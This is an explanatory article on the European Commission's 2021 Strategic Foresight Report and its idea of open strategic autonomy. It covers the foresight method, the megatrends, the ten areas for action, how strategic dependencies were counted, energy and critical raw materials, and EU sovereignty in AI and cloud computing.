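# The European Commission's 2021 Strategic Foresight Report: "The EU's capacity and freedom to act"

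## How the report was made and the four megatrends it describes

The European Commission's *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* is a 22-page policy document about how freely the European Union (EU) will be able to pursue its own aims between the early 2020s and 2050. The Commission, the EU's executive, adopted it on 8 September 2021 under its president, Ursula von der Leyen. Maroš Šefčovič, one of her vice-presidents, was in charge of foresight. The Commission describes four global megatrends and proposes ten areas in which the EU could strengthen its "open strategic autonomy", meaning its ability to set its own priorities while staying open to trade and cooperation.

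The report is a Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can use Communications to set out its thinking, announce laws it intends to propose and steer debate, but Communications are not legally binding. New obligations for member states or companies need a regulation or a directive, which Parliament and the Council normally have to agree to. The report therefore has influence mostly through the Commission's own planning. Šefčovič (2021), in *College read-out on the 2021 Strategic Foresight Report*, said that the Commission had adopted it in time to inform the next Work Programme, its yearly list of planned proposals.

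The series began in 2020 with a report on resilience, written during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 2021 edition addressed the geopolitical side of resilience. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, lists later editions for 2022, 2023 and 2025 on its *Strategic Foresight Reports* page. A JRC study laid the groundwork for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions.

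### The foresight process

The questions and answers accompanying the European Commission's *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* define foresight as exploring, anticipating and shaping the future by using collective intelligence in a structured way. Foresight is strategic when an institution uses it to inform its own policies. Unlike a forecaster, who commits to one outcome, a foresight team works out several plausible futures and asks which of today's decisions would hold up in each.

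Foresight work draws on megatrends and scenarios. A megatrend is a slow, large-scale change, such as ageing or digitalisation, that shapes many policy fields for decades. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, in which trends, uncertainties and events interact. The Joint Research Centre's *Reference Foresight Scenarios of the Global Standing of the European Union* (2023) stresses that scenarios are neither predictions nor extrapolations from the past.

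The Joint Research Centre (JRC) carried out the study for the 2021 report over about nine months. According to the JRC's *Looking at the future of EU's Open Strategic Autonomy by 2040*, more than a hundred experts and stakeholders took part, and the work covered geopolitics, technology, the economy, the environment and society. Cagnin, Muench and colleagues published the results in *Shaping and securing the EU's open strategic autonomy by 2040 and beyond*.

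The study team reviewed the literature and existing policies to establish what the EU could already do, where it depended on others and which trends were likely to matter. It consulted member states, the EU institutions, academics, think tanks, civil society organisations and business representatives. It also ran a Delphi survey, in which experts assess statements about the future, usually over more than one round so that they can revise their answers after seeing the rest of the panel's views. According to the Joint Research Centre, the experts assessed and ranked "forward-looking issues" by their relevance to the EU's open strategic autonomy towards 2040. The ranking shows how important the panel considered each issue, not how probable it is, and it depends on who sat on the panel. The members came from Commission departments and the EU's diplomatic service as well as from outside.

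The scenario work began in 2020 and took place online because of the pandemic. A working group from 20 Commission departments met in eight workshops. Its members first listed 49 assumptions they held about the EU's standing in 2040, so that the scenarios could later challenge them. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre then studied seven areas and turned the findings into "factor cards", each with a question and several possible answers. On the regulation card, for instance, the question is whether countries' rules will align, and the possible answers are loose alignment with fierce competition between standards, strong regional blocs, or a slow consensus that nobody enforces well.

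Small groups each picked three to five cards from different areas and combined them into a short story about the future. The 22 stories had titles such as "Closed strategic autonomy" and "Tech and Bling run the show". The team grouped them into four prototype scenarios, then tested and refined these with a wider range of experts.

The JRC built its scenarios from many factors. Many foresight teams instead choose the two most important and uncertain drivers, cross them as the axes of a grid and write one scenario for each quadrant. The JRC's method allows for richer stories but makes it harder to see which assumption separates one future from another.

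The 2021 study contained early versions of the four scenarios, under the names Green Leadership, Complex Prosperity, Economic Growth Above All and Retreat Inwards. The JRC went on revising them and published the final set in 2023 under new names:

- In Storms, societies have turned inwards, and nations and regional blocs have grown stronger.
- In Endgame, growth and competitiveness come before well-being and social equality.
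- In Struggling synergies, countries act together against climate change but neglect other aspects of sustainability.
- In Opposing views, a "regenerative" and an "exploitative" alliance each try to impose their own model on the world.

"Retreat Inwards" seems to be a forerunner of "Storms", and "Economic Growth Above All" a forerunner of "Endgame". "Green Leadership" probably became "Struggling synergies". The link between "Complex Prosperity" and "Opposing views" is much less obvious from the names.

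### From four futures to one list of trends

None of the four scenarios appears by name in the Communication. The European Commission mentions scenario building in a footnote on method, and near the end it calls for work towards "the most favourable scenario", without describing that scenario or any less favourable one. The Commission also moved the horizon from 2040 to 2050. The extra decade causes little trouble for population and climate, because demographers and climate scientists routinely model that far ahead. It is more of a problem for technology, and the passage on the digital megatrend contains no dated figure beyond 2030.

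The Communication presents a single list of trends instead of several scenarios. The main drawback is that readers can't test a policy against a future in which it would fail. For example, the final version of the Storms scenario has local technology standards and a retreat from multilateral cooperation. A plan that relies on international standards bodies or a reformed World Trade Organization would do badly there, but it might do well in Struggling synergies, where countries still look for consensus. The Joint Research Centre recommends this kind of stress test and advises policymakers to use all four scenarios as a set. The Communication describes only one future, in which the trends continue, and the main open question is how ambitious the EU will be in response.

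Leaving out the alternatives can reasonably be defended, because a short political document cannot include everything and the JRC's study was available to anyone who wanted them. The Commission also hedged many of its statements with "could" and "likely". But each hedge applies to a single figure, so readers cannot learn from them which uncertainties would occur together, which is what scenarios are meant to work out.

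### Climate change and other environmental pressures

The European Commission cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the World Meteorological Organization for its climate projections. It wrote that warming would likely pass 1.5°C within two decades and head towards 2°C by 2050, and that the first single year at 1.5°C could come within five years. This happened in 2024, the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average, although the threshold in climate agreements refers to a long-term average.

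Much of the rest concerns water and food. More than 40% of the EU's agricultural imports could become highly vulnerable to drought by 2050, and droughts could cost the EU economy over €65 billion a year by 2100. Both figures come from journal articles published in 2021. The Commission also linked the loss of animal habitats and the overuse of antibiotics to a higher risk of pandemics. It stated categorically, without citing a source, that farming zones "will not move northwards", because a weaker Gulf Stream would bring more cold waves to northern Europe.

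The European Commission's summary page for the *2021 Strategic Foresight Report* states some figures with more certainty than the Communication does. The Communication cites an estimate from the Red Cross movement that over 200 million people a year "could need" humanitarian assistance by 2050, partly because of climate-related disasters. The summary page says 200 million people "will be in need" of it.

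### Hyperconnectivity, quantum computing and automation

Hyperconnectivity is the growing connection of people, objects and places through digital networks. The European Commission treated it as the force behind the whole digital megatrend, more important than any single invention. Once a car, a heating system or a hospital pump has sensors and a network link, it produces data, and its maker can sell services that use those data. Separate industries then begin to converge. For example, a carmaker needs software, mapping and telecommunications, and firms from those fields can move into transport. The Commission expected this to lead to new products, business models and patterns of life and work.

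These links also create risks. An attack on a network, or a fault in it, can stop physical systems from working, and the Commission gave pipelines and hospitals as examples. It also listed the theft of data and intellectual property, electronic waste, and rising demand for energy and scarce materials. It did not estimate how large any of these risks might become, or whether some kinds of connection are more dangerous than others. This is a gap because the number of devices is a poor guide to danger, and one piece of software that every hospital in a country depends on may matter more than a million separate thermostats.

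The report's headline projection is that the number of connected devices "might increase" from 30.4 billion in 2020 to 200 billion in 2030. The Commission gave no source for either number and did not define a device. The projection implies growth of about 21% a year, which would have meant roughly 78 billion devices in 2025. The market-research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21 billion that year. Its count leaves out phones and computers, but even with another 15 billion devices added, the total would be less than half of what the projection requires. The number of devices has grown, as the report expected, but 200 billion by 2030 looks out of reach and is a poor basis for planning.

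The report made a more modest promise about quantum computing. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small physical systems to do certain calculations that conventional machines handle badly. A computer with quantum acceleration is, roughly, a conventional supercomputer that can pass part of a task to a quantum processor. The Commission wrote that the EU would have its first one by 2025 and, given investment, could be at the cutting edge by 2030. The footnote cites another Commission Communication from earlier in 2021, so this was a policy target, not an independent forecast.

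On a generous reading, the EU met the deadline. In June 2025 its supercomputing partnership, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, inaugurated a quantum computer in Poznań, Poland, at a centre that also runs conventional supercomputers. The machine has about 20 qubits, the basic units of quantum information. An ordinary computer can simulate a system of that size, so the machine does not yet provide practical acceleration. The 2030 goal of being at the cutting edge is harder to judge because the Commission did not define "cutting edge".

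The two figures on automation differ considerably in quality. The Commission reported that about 14% of adult workers in the EU faced a very high risk of automation, citing a 2018 paper by the economist Konstantinos Pouliakas. This is an estimate of exposure based on the tasks people do in their jobs, not a prediction that 14% of workers will lose them. A later count of redundancies therefore could not by itself confirm or refute it.

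The other figure is that "50% of current jobs globally could be automated". The footnote reads only "Source: European Commission". The figure appears with no date, method or explanation of whether automating a job means a machine does all of its tasks or only most of them, so nobody can check it. Both figures also predate the language models that now write software and draft documents, so they mostly reflect an earlier idea of which work machines could do. Two years later, the Joint Research Centre listed the effects of automation on society among its "major unknowns", which was a more defensible position.

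### Pressure on democracy

The European Commission used two indices to assess the state of democracy. Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation, found that 2020 was the fifteenth year in a row in which political rights and civil liberties declined worldwide. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg found that 34% of the world's people lived in countries where democracy was weakening, and 4% in countries where it was strengthening. The Commission expected tension between rival models of government to persist. It also expected states, criminal groups and businesses to use new tools and online platforms to spread disinformation on a large scale.

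This part contains no numerical projection, so only its direction can be tested. The decline continued in 2021, the year of publication, when 60 countries lost ground and 25 gained, according to Freedom House data reproduced by the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The JRC also noted that European governments had become more open and had begun to draft some policies with citizens.

### Shifts in the global order and demography

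The population figures are the most reliable in the report, since most of the adults of 2040 are already alive. The European Commission used United Nations projections of a world population of 8.5 billion in 2030 and 9.7 billion in 2050. It expected the EU's population to shrink to just over 420 million by then, or 4.3% of the total. The median age in the EU would rise from 43.9 in 2020 to 48.2 in 2050, and Europe's working-age population would fall by about 16%. According to a 2019 JRC study, the EU could have 135 dependent non-workers for every 100 workers by 2050 if the trend in dependency continued. But that ratio would change if people retired later, more women took paid work or immigration rose, all of which the Commission recommended elsewhere in the report.

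Economic weight was also moving east. The G7 group of rich democracies produced about 40% of world output, down from over 60% in 1975. The combined economies of seven large emerging countries, including China, India and Brazil, were about two-thirds the size of the G7's, and the Commission expected this ratio to reverse by 2050.

The report described China as "set to become the biggest economy before the end of this decade". This claim rests on long-term projections that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in July 2018, before the pandemic. The Commission used nominal output in current US dollars, so a weaker Chinese currency or falling prices in China would delay the date when China overtakes the United States, even if China produced more every year. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in price levels, China had already overtaken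 the United States, as the Commission noted in a footnote.

The projection looks unlikely to come true in nominal terms. International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025 put American output at about $30 trillion and Chinese output at about $19 trillion. To catch up by 2030, China's economy would have to grow roughly nine percentage points a year faster than America's in dollar terms. A sharp rise in the Chinese currency could close part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Commission's broader expectation, that competition between the United States and China could define the geopolitical landscape, does not depend on which economy is larger.

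### The objections of the Economic and Social Committee

The most detailed criticism of the process came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society organisations. Its plenary approved its opinion, *2021 Annual Foresight Report* (2022), on 23 March 2022 by 199 votes to 3. The Commission had formally requested the opinion on 1 March 2022, almost six months after adopting its own report.

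In *Strategic foresight*, a news item on the vote from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), Sandra Parthie, who drafted the opinion, said the EESC had mostly worked "downstream in commenting on it, rather than upstream in shaping it". The item adds that the Committee had received the 2020 and 2021 reports in draft, so the dispute was mainly about helping to choose their questions, rather than seeing the text. Parthie argued that civil society groups are well placed to notice weak signals, the early and scattered signs of a new trend.

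In its opinion on the report, the European Economic and Social Committee criticised the process as closed, with limited consultation. That is somewhat harsh, since the JRC had involved civil society organisations and business representatives, although taking part in a survey or discussion gives an organisation little say over a study's design. The Committee also said the report left out subjects including inflation, rising energy prices and the future financing of social security. It had finished its draft before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it was not raising these objections in response to the war.

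For the 2022 report, the JRC presented its work to the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) at an early stage and discussed it there, which Parthie welcomed. But the EESC's *Strategic foresight 2022* (2023) again asked for involvement "from the very beginning", and for scenarios in which the EU misses its objectives. The JRC had built its 2022 study by working backwards from the goals of the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. This method gives less attention to failure.

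The European Economic and Social Committee objected to the 2021 report's method. It agreed that the four megatrends mattered, but could not see what made the document a work of foresight. It cited a British government project on obesity as an example of a report with a transparent method. The Committee found the ten areas for action generally relevant, but said the Commission had not shown how they followed from the trends and uncertainties.

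## Open strategic autonomy and the ten areas for action

The European Commission chose its ten areas for action to strengthen the EU's "open strategic autonomy", a term the Communication does not define. The Commission had explained it in two documents earlier in 2021. *Trade Policy Review* (2021), a strategy document from February, describes it as the EU's ability to make its own choices and influence events abroad through leadership and cooperation. The EU would keep the benefits of trade and cooperation, and would use its own tools against unfair practices where necessary. *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021), a staff working document from May, gives a formal definition with a narrower, economic focus: the ability to shape global economic governance and build mutually beneficial relations, while protecting the EU from unfair practices and making supply chains more diverse and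 robust.

In its summary of the foresight study, the Joint Research Centre focused more on weak points. It suggested making the EU's industries more resilient "in order to avoid one-sided dependencies" and building alliances with like-minded countries. A working definition of open strategic autonomy based on these accounts is the EU's ability to set and pursue its own priorities, and to reduce one-sided dependencies, while staying open to trade and cooperation.

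Open strategic autonomy is different from self-sufficiency. An economy that buys a product from ten countries is hard to blackmail, even if it makes none of that product itself. The Commission did not want the EU to stop importing. By its own figures, 60% of the EU's imports go into making EU goods.

Open strategic autonomy also differs from the older, military sense of strategic autonomy, which meant being able to defend Europe and run operations without relying on the United States. According to The Strategist's *Making European strategic autonomy work*, the term "strategic autonomy" first appeared in an official EU document in 2013, became a principle of foreign policy in 2016 and reached economic policy in 2020. Gehrke (2022) explains in *EU Open Strategic Autonomy and the Trappings of Geoeconomics* that the Commission's trade department thought autonomy neither possible nor desirable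 for an economy that depends on exports. But the term had already appeared in too many speeches to be dropped, so officials who favoured free trade added "open".

The compromise left much unsettled. Sabine Weyand, the head of the trade department, said that the EU acts with others wherever it can and alone wherever it must. Gehrke points out that nobody defined when each applies. A 2025 call for research proposals, listed in the EU's research database CORDIS, still asked applicants to contribute to "conceptual clarity".

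### Capacity to act and freedom to act

The 2021 report's subtitle names both capacity and freedom to act, but the text does not distinguish between them. Capacity to act means having the necessary resources, such as money, factories, skills and equipment. Freedom to act means that no outside government or company can block a decision or make it too costly to carry out.

The EU's dealings with Iran show that it can have the capacity to act without the freedom to do so. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, the EU wanted trade with Iran to continue. European firms had goods to sell, and a 1996 EU law, the Blocking Statute, forbade them to comply with the American sanctions. According to Gehrke, the law had almost no practical effect, because firms that depended on the US-dominated financial system complied anyway. In 2019 France, Germany and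 the United Kingdom set up a payment channel called INSTEX to get around this problem. At the time Gehrke wrote, it had handled a single transaction, for medical goods that the sanctions already exempted.

No foreign power was stopping the EU from launching its own satellites, but it lacked the capacity to do so. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket flew for the last time in July 2023, a year before its successor's first flight. With no suitable rocket of its own ready, the EU paid the American company SpaceX to launch four of its Galileo navigation satellites in 2024.

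These problems need different remedies. More investment in rockets would have closed the launch gap, but more factories would not have helped firms trade with Iran, because the obstacle was their reliance on the dollar. The European Commission recognised this second kind of problem and recommended wider international use of the euro, partly to protect against other countries' sanctions.

### The argument behind the report

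The Commission never sets out its reasoning in one place, but the Communication relies on four claims:

1. The world is becoming more contested.
2. Dependence lets others limit the EU's choices.
3. Openness is a source of wealth and influence.
4. Investment, standards and partnerships can therefore cut dependencies without closing the economy.

The claim about a more contested world has held up well. The trade review cited the International Monetary Fund's finding that trade restrictions imposed in 2017–2019 affected more trade than those of 2009–2016. The war in Ukraine and the tariff disputes of 2025 came later. Gehrke describes similar efforts to become more self-reliant in the United States, Japan, India and China. These policies also reinforce each other, because a measure that one government considers defensive gives its trading partners a new reason to worry about their own supplies.

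Dependence gives a supplier power only when the buyer cannot replace it quickly and needs the trade more than the supplier does. Often the need is mutual. In the staff working document, European Commission officials found that the United States depended on the EU for more products than the EU did on the United States. *A Forward-Thinking Approach to Open Strategic Autonomy*, published by ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, goes further and argues that trade data show no critical dependencies outside a few products such as minerals and energy commodities. That is a fair warning against treating every import as a threat, but it is only partly reassuring because the EU ran into serious trouble with minerals and energy in 2022 and 2025.

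The European Commission argued that openness benefits the EU, reporting that exports supported 35 million jobs in the EU, up from 20 million in 2000, and that greater openness to imports since 1995 had raised EU income by about €550 billion. The jobs figure, calculated by the Commission's own trade department, does not subtract jobs lost to foreign competition. The general point is still sound. Open trade helped the EU find new suppliers of face masks during the first wave of COVID-19, for instance. The link between openness and influence is weaker over the long run, because part of the EU's influence comes from the size of its market, and the Commission expected 85% of world growth to come from outside the EU by 2024.

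The last claim is the weakest. The dangers of dependence and the value of openness are reasons for the EU to want less dependence and plenty of openness, but they don't show that it can have both. Molthof and Köbben (2022), in *How to ‘open’ Strategic Autonomy*, a policy brief from the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, find that the two aims can be compatible and even support each other, but that there is "an inherent tension" between them. Tools that the EU designs to protect itself against coercion or unfair trade can become protectionist. Trading partners may also mistake the EU's measures for protectionism and retaliate. Several reacted that way to the EU's planned carbon charge on imports.

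The tension also exists inside the EU. Subsidies for strategic industries favour member states with larger budgets and big firms with government connections, which can distort competition in the single market. Molthof and Köbben note that the "autonomy" half of the concept had prompted a lively debate, but the "open" half very little. To fill the gap, they propose that the EU aim to avoid protectionism and the appearance of it, keep competition fair within the single market, strengthen alliances with like-minded partners, and support a rules-based world trading system.

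The claim therefore holds better for some tools than for others. Finding suppliers in more foreign countries serves both aims, because it reduces dependence through wider trade. Subsidies and limits on foreign takeovers also reduce dependence, but they make the economy somewhat less open. The Commission recommended both kinds of measure without saying how much openness it would give up for a given gain in security.

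### The ten areas

Most of the ten areas combine several policies. The table gives one proposal from each.

| Area | Example of a proposal | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Health and food | Have a new health emergency authority, HERA, help prepare a yearly report on preparedness | Specific: a named body with a task |
| 2. Energy | Develop smart grids and low-carbon technologies, including with partner countries | Figures for 2050, but few steps towards them |
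| 3. Data, AI and advanced technologies | Screen foreign takeovers of chip production more tightly | Names a tool, but not when to use it |
| 4. Critical raw materials | Explore seabed and space mining under internationally agreed principles | An aim |
| 5. Standards | Take a leading role in international standards bodies | An aim |
| 6. Economy and finance | Complete the Capital Markets Union and Banking Union, which would integrate national financial markets | Specific projects without a date |
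| 7. Skills | Prolong working lives; one more year could add four million workers | An estimated effect, but no measure to achieve it |
| 8. Defence and space | Recognise the EU's space infrastructure as strategic | Mostly an aim |
| 9. Global partnerships | Restore the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes | A specific goal that needs other countries' consent |
| 10. Institutions | Monitor the vulnerabilities of member states with "resilience dashboards" | Specific: a tool already in development |

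The most specific items were largely ones the Commission had already begun. It had announced HERA in 2020, promised the dashboards in its first foresight report and been working on the Capital Markets Union since 2015. The Communication tends to be vague on newer topics, such as space mining.

The report does not rank the ten areas by priority or set a budget or timetable for them. It does cite large sums. For example, the European Commission estimated that the EU would need to invest an additional €470 billion a year to meet its 2030 climate and environmental targets. But the report committed no money to this investment, and the Commission expected private investors to contribute on a massive scale.

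The report does not rank the ten areas by priority, which is a problem because they compete. The lack of budgets matters less, since other documents can provide them. The Commission acknowledged that wind turbines and electric cars reduce the need for imported fuel but increase the need for imported minerals. Gehrke similarly criticised EU trade strategy for listing interests and values without ranking them for cases where they conflict. The investment agreement that the EU and China reached in principle in late 2020 was one such case. Critics thought its gains in market access were too small to justify weak provisions on labour rights and a missed chance to act together with the incoming Biden administration.

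None of the ten areas is devoted to social policy. The European Economic and Social Committee objected that "social security systems are not even mentioned in the report". This is slightly overstated, since the section on skills mentions "access to social security" once and the section on the economy mentions protecting people against "social risks", but the Committee was right in substance. The Commission projected a sharp rise in the number of dependants per worker by 2050, but it discussed ageing mainly as a shortage of workers and never asked how member states would pay for pensions and care.

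### How the Commission counted strategic dependencies

The staff working document defines a dependency as reliance on a few suppliers combined with limited capacity to produce a substitute at home. A dependency is strategic when it affects critical interests such as security, health or the green and digital transitions. The European Commission added that a strategic dependency must limit the EU's freedom to "make decisions and act according to its own priorities", which is also the subject of the foresight report.

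To find dependencies, officials ran about 5,200 imported products through three tests. A product counted as dependent if it passed all of them:

- **Concentration:** take each non-EU country's share of the EU's imports from outside the bloc, square it and add up the results. The total had to exceed 0.4, which is what two and a half suppliers of equal size would produce.
- **Foreign share:** imports from outside the EU had to make up more than half of all imports by member states, including those from each other.
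- **Substitution:** imports from outside the EU had to be worth more than all of the member states' exports of the product. Officials used exports as a stand-in for production because detailed production data had too many gaps.

About 390 products passed, and officials kept the 137 in "sensitive ecosystems" such as health, energy-intensive industry, electronics and defence. These made up about 6% of the EU's goods imports by value, and China supplied roughly half of that value. Ninety-nine of them were raw materials, processed materials and chemicals. Officials then picked out 34 products that looked especially vulnerable because few countries exported them and the EU's own versions sold at very different prices, which suggested that they might not be good substitutes. A written question from the European Parliament (2021) requested the full list of 34, since the Commission had published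 only a few examples.

The count is a reasonable first screen, and the officials acknowledged several of its limits. It covers only goods, so it misses reliance on foreign cloud computing or payment systems. The product categories are broad enough that a specialised component can go unnoticed within a well-supplied group. The data describe one point in time, and data on defence goods are incomplete.

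The officials also acknowledged that the tests don't account for who the supplier is. If half of a product's imports came from a country with a hostile government and the other half came in equal shares from five friendly countries, the concentration score would be only 0.30, too low to count. The tests can also miss indirect reliance. If the EU buys motors from several countries that all use Chinese magnets, its supply of motors looks well diversified.

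The tests also measure how concentrated imports are but give little indication of how much harm a disruption would do. Magerman (2026), in *Quantifying strategic dependance*, criticises the reliance on cut-off values and instead estimates how much a rise in import prices would cost consumers. By that measure, the most important products are petroleum oils, liquefied natural gas, iron ores and some basic metals. This method ranks products by importance, which the 2021 count does not, but a price model is less suited to shortages that cannot be resolved in time at any price.

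The Commission later revised its method. Using the new one, Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu (2023) found 204 dependent products in *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU’s strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities*. Because the method had changed, the increase from 137 does not show that the EU had become about 50% more dependent in two years.

### Energy and the missing supplier

The European Commission expected climate neutrality to help cut the EU's energy import dependency from about 60% to 15% by 2050. Climate neutrality would reduce imports because Europe buys most of its oil and gas abroad but can generate wind and solar power at home. A footnote cites Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for both figures, but this doesn't explain the 15%, since Eurostat measures the current rate and does not model energy use in 2050.

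The measure also counts a unit of Norwegian gas the same as a unit of Russian gas. It excludes solar panels and battery minerals because they are not fuels. Eurostat records nuclear power as domestic even when the uranium is imported. The EU could reach 15% and still depend heavily on foreign suppliers for its energy equipment.

The report's energy section does not mention Russia, which supplied about 45% of the EU's imported gas in 2021. The Commission wrote about oil and gas exporters there chiefly as "vulnerable producing states" that would need help as their revenues fell. Two days after the report came out, the Russian company Gazprom announced that it had finished building Nord Stream 2, a second large gas pipeline to Germany. Five months later, in February 2022, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and over the following months it cut most of its pipeline deliveries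 to the EU.

Elsewhere in the Communication, the Commission predicted continued tensions with Russia, warned that conflict near the EU's borders might grow, and called the direction of the relationship "potentially dangerous". But it discussed Russia's hostility and the EU's excessive fuel imports in separate sections, and never raised the question of what would happen if Russia stopped selling fuel to the EU. A scenario exercise is well suited to raising that question.

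After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Economic and Social Committee said that no foresight exercise could ignore the war, and applied this to the 2021 report as well as the coming one. The 2021 report was written before the war, but the Commission could have examined a gas cut-off, since Russia had already interrupted supplies through Ukraine in 2006 and 2009.

*Strategic Autonomy and Europe’s Industrial Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the Italian international affairs institute IAI, describes how the EU first replaced Russian gas with other gas, mainly liquefied natural gas from the United States and Qatar, and then sped up the building of renewable power. Russia's share of EU gas imports had dropped to about 19% by 2024. Overall energy import dependency barely changed and was still about 58% in 2023, so in the short run the EU changed its suppliers far more than it reduced its imports.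 The Foresight Report's long-term remedy was sensible, but it would have taken effect decades too late for the winter of 2022.

### Critical raw materials and China's export controls

The report was much more accurate about raw materials. The European Commission expected demand for minerals such as lithium and cobalt to rise just as the main suppliers became more willing to restrict exports. It also admitted that finding new suppliers would often be difficult, because some minerals occur in few places and a handful of producers control the market. In a second round of reviews in 2022, the Commission singled out magnesium and rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics, as possible vulnerabilities.

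China restricted exports of seven rare earths in 2025, the European Central Bank notes. Exporters needed a licence from April, and delays soon forced some European car-parts makers to halt production lines. The foresight report had named four of the seven: samarium, dysprosium and yttrium, which aircraft makers use, and scandium, which goes into small drones. In October 2025 China announced wider controls, covering five more rare earths and some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese material. It then suspended the wider controls until November 2026 under a truce with the United States, but kept the April licence requirement. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they could strengthen Japan's armed forces.

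The Commission was therefore right about the direction, but it gave less thought to the possibility that a dispute between other countries would harm the EU. Good relations with a supplier offer limited protection when its restrictions target another country. The ECB describes China's earlier restrictions on critical metals as a response to American controls on semiconductor exports, and the April 2025 licences followed new American tariffs.

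The report's remedy was also milder than what followed. The Commission wrote in 2021 that industry was in most cases "best placed" to reduce strategic dependencies by diversifying, recycling and finding substitutes. But a firm that pays extra for a secure supply bears the whole cost, while its competitors buy the cheaper Chinese material. The staff working document had recognised a few months earlier that a disruption can cost the public more than the importer loses in profits, which may justify government action.

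The EU moved in that direction with the Critical Raw Materials Act, which took effect in May 2024. The act sets 2030 benchmarks for the EU to mine 10% of the raw materials it classes as strategic and uses each year, process 40%, recycle 25%, and get no more than 65% of any one of them from a single outside country. In December 2025 the Commission added the RESourceEU plan, with €3 billion to speed up projects and preparations for joint purchasing and stockpiling. Most of this fits the "open" half of the concept, since the 65% limit pushes buyers towards more foreign suppliers. But new mines and refineries often take a decade or more to open, and a licensing delay in China can stop a European factory within weeks.

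## Technological sovereignty in AI and data

Besides energy and raw materials, the Commission was concerned about the EU's reliance on foreign digital technology. Technological sovereignty is the ability to develop, obtain and govern key technologies under one's own rules. The Commission used the narrower term "digital sovereignty" for data and computing, and wrote that this would depend on the EU's capacity to store, extract and process data while meeting requirements of trust, security and fundamental rights.

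Technological sovereignty combines legal and practical control. Legal control depends on whose rules apply to a technology and whether anyone can enforce them, while practical control depends on who can build, run and replace it. A government can easily have legal control without practical control. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of writing on AI sovereignty, gives the example of a public service that wants to leave its cloud provider. Staff may have to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the login system and learn new tools. The state keeps its legal authority over the service throughout, but it may have no practical way to switch without disruption.

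In *Sovereignty in the digital era*, Baldoni and Di Luna (2025) put more weight on capability. They argue that a country needs continuous access to dependable technology, ideally from several providers, including at least one good regional provider if it has no global provider of its own. The EU has regional providers, such as OVHcloud in cloud computing and Mistral in AI, but Baldoni and Di Luna found no global EU provider of cloud services or complex AI.

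### What the Commission said about AI in 2021

The report's third area for action covers AI, data and semiconductors. The European Commission rated the EU's capabilities in AI, big data and robotics as similar to Japan's and behind those of the United States and China, but gave no figures for this ranking. More generally, the EU accounted for almost 20% of the world's research and development, publications and patents, but lagged in private investment in research.

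The Commission expected companies and public authorities to use more AI, and decision-makers to rely more on big data and advanced analytics, which can give early signs of a crisis, detect illness early and spot military activity from a distance. It described AI and space technology as strategic means of countering hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as cyber espionage. It also named AI among the emerging technologies for which the EU was competing to set standards first.

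The Commission wrote near the end of the report that a future driven by big data, AI and quantum technology would be "non-linear and fraught with uncertainties". In a non-linear process, steady progress can suddenly produce a large change, so past trends are unreliable for predicting what comes next. This described what followed in AI well, but the Commission did not say what kind of sudden change it had in mind or how the EU should respond.

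The report gives its main estimate of the economic benefits in a footnote. Simulations the Commission published in 2020 suggested that new digital technologies could add €2.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2030, an increase of 14.1% from 2017. The footnote also says that the effect of the digital economy on GDP and productivity "is still debated" and that some economists find little effect. The main text therefore says only that digital technologies "may have a positive effect".

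That caution was justified. An increase of 14.1% over 13 years is about 1% a year, which is a lot for an economy that usually grows by 1% or 2% a year. The two figures also imply a starting GDP of about €15.6 trillion, which is close to the EU's 2017 output with the United Kingdom included, whereas the 27 remaining members produced about €13 trillion. The estimate covers all digital technologies, so it does not show how much the Commission expected from AI.

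### Can the EU lag in AI and lead in trustworthy AI?

The European Commission ranked the EU behind the United States and China, but wrote that the EU should "safeguard its leading edge" in developing and deploying trustworthy AI. An expert group advising the Commission had defined trustworthy AI in 2019 as lawful, ethical and robust. The foresight report contains no evidence that the EU was ahead in making such systems.

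The two statements can both be true for some kinds of AI. A hospital system that reads one type of scan does not need the world's largest model, and a European firm with good data and careful testing could build the best such system. The EU can also lead in writing rules or auditing products without making the products.

A region that lags in building the most advanced AI systems will find it much harder to lead in making them trustworthy. Much of a model's behaviour depends on choices its developer makes during training, such as which data to use and which behaviour to reward. A customer or regulator who sees only the finished model has less information and fewer ways to fix a problem. The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) later came close to this view, stating that embedding European values requires influence over how engineers build systems and "what goals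 they optimise for".

Later research for the Joint Research Centre also gives little support to a general European lead. In *A two-dimensional index to quantify EU-27 autonomy in industrial ecosystems*, Kroll (2023) assessed the EU's open strategic autonomy in innovation and production. Kroll found obvious vulnerabilities in the digital sector, most prominently in AI and big data. Weaknesses in other fields were less obviously harmful. Kroll also warned that international research partnerships could create hidden dependencies, and considered the role of the United States particularly critical because its firms and technologies play a large part in European innovation. The Commission's 2021 report had treated the United States mainly as an ally and competitor rather than a source of dependence.

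### The cloud argument

The European Commission concluded that the EU should build its own capacity to store data. Most of the data produced in the EU was stored and processed by non-EU cloud companies, which rent out computing power and storage over a network. The data could therefore be subject to foreign law, and foreign companies earned money from processing it.

The 2021 report gave no market shares, but later figures support its premise. EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law. Because the market has been growing, a constant share still means more business for these providers. Three non-EU companies, which the 2025 foresight report names as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, now hold over 70% of the European market.

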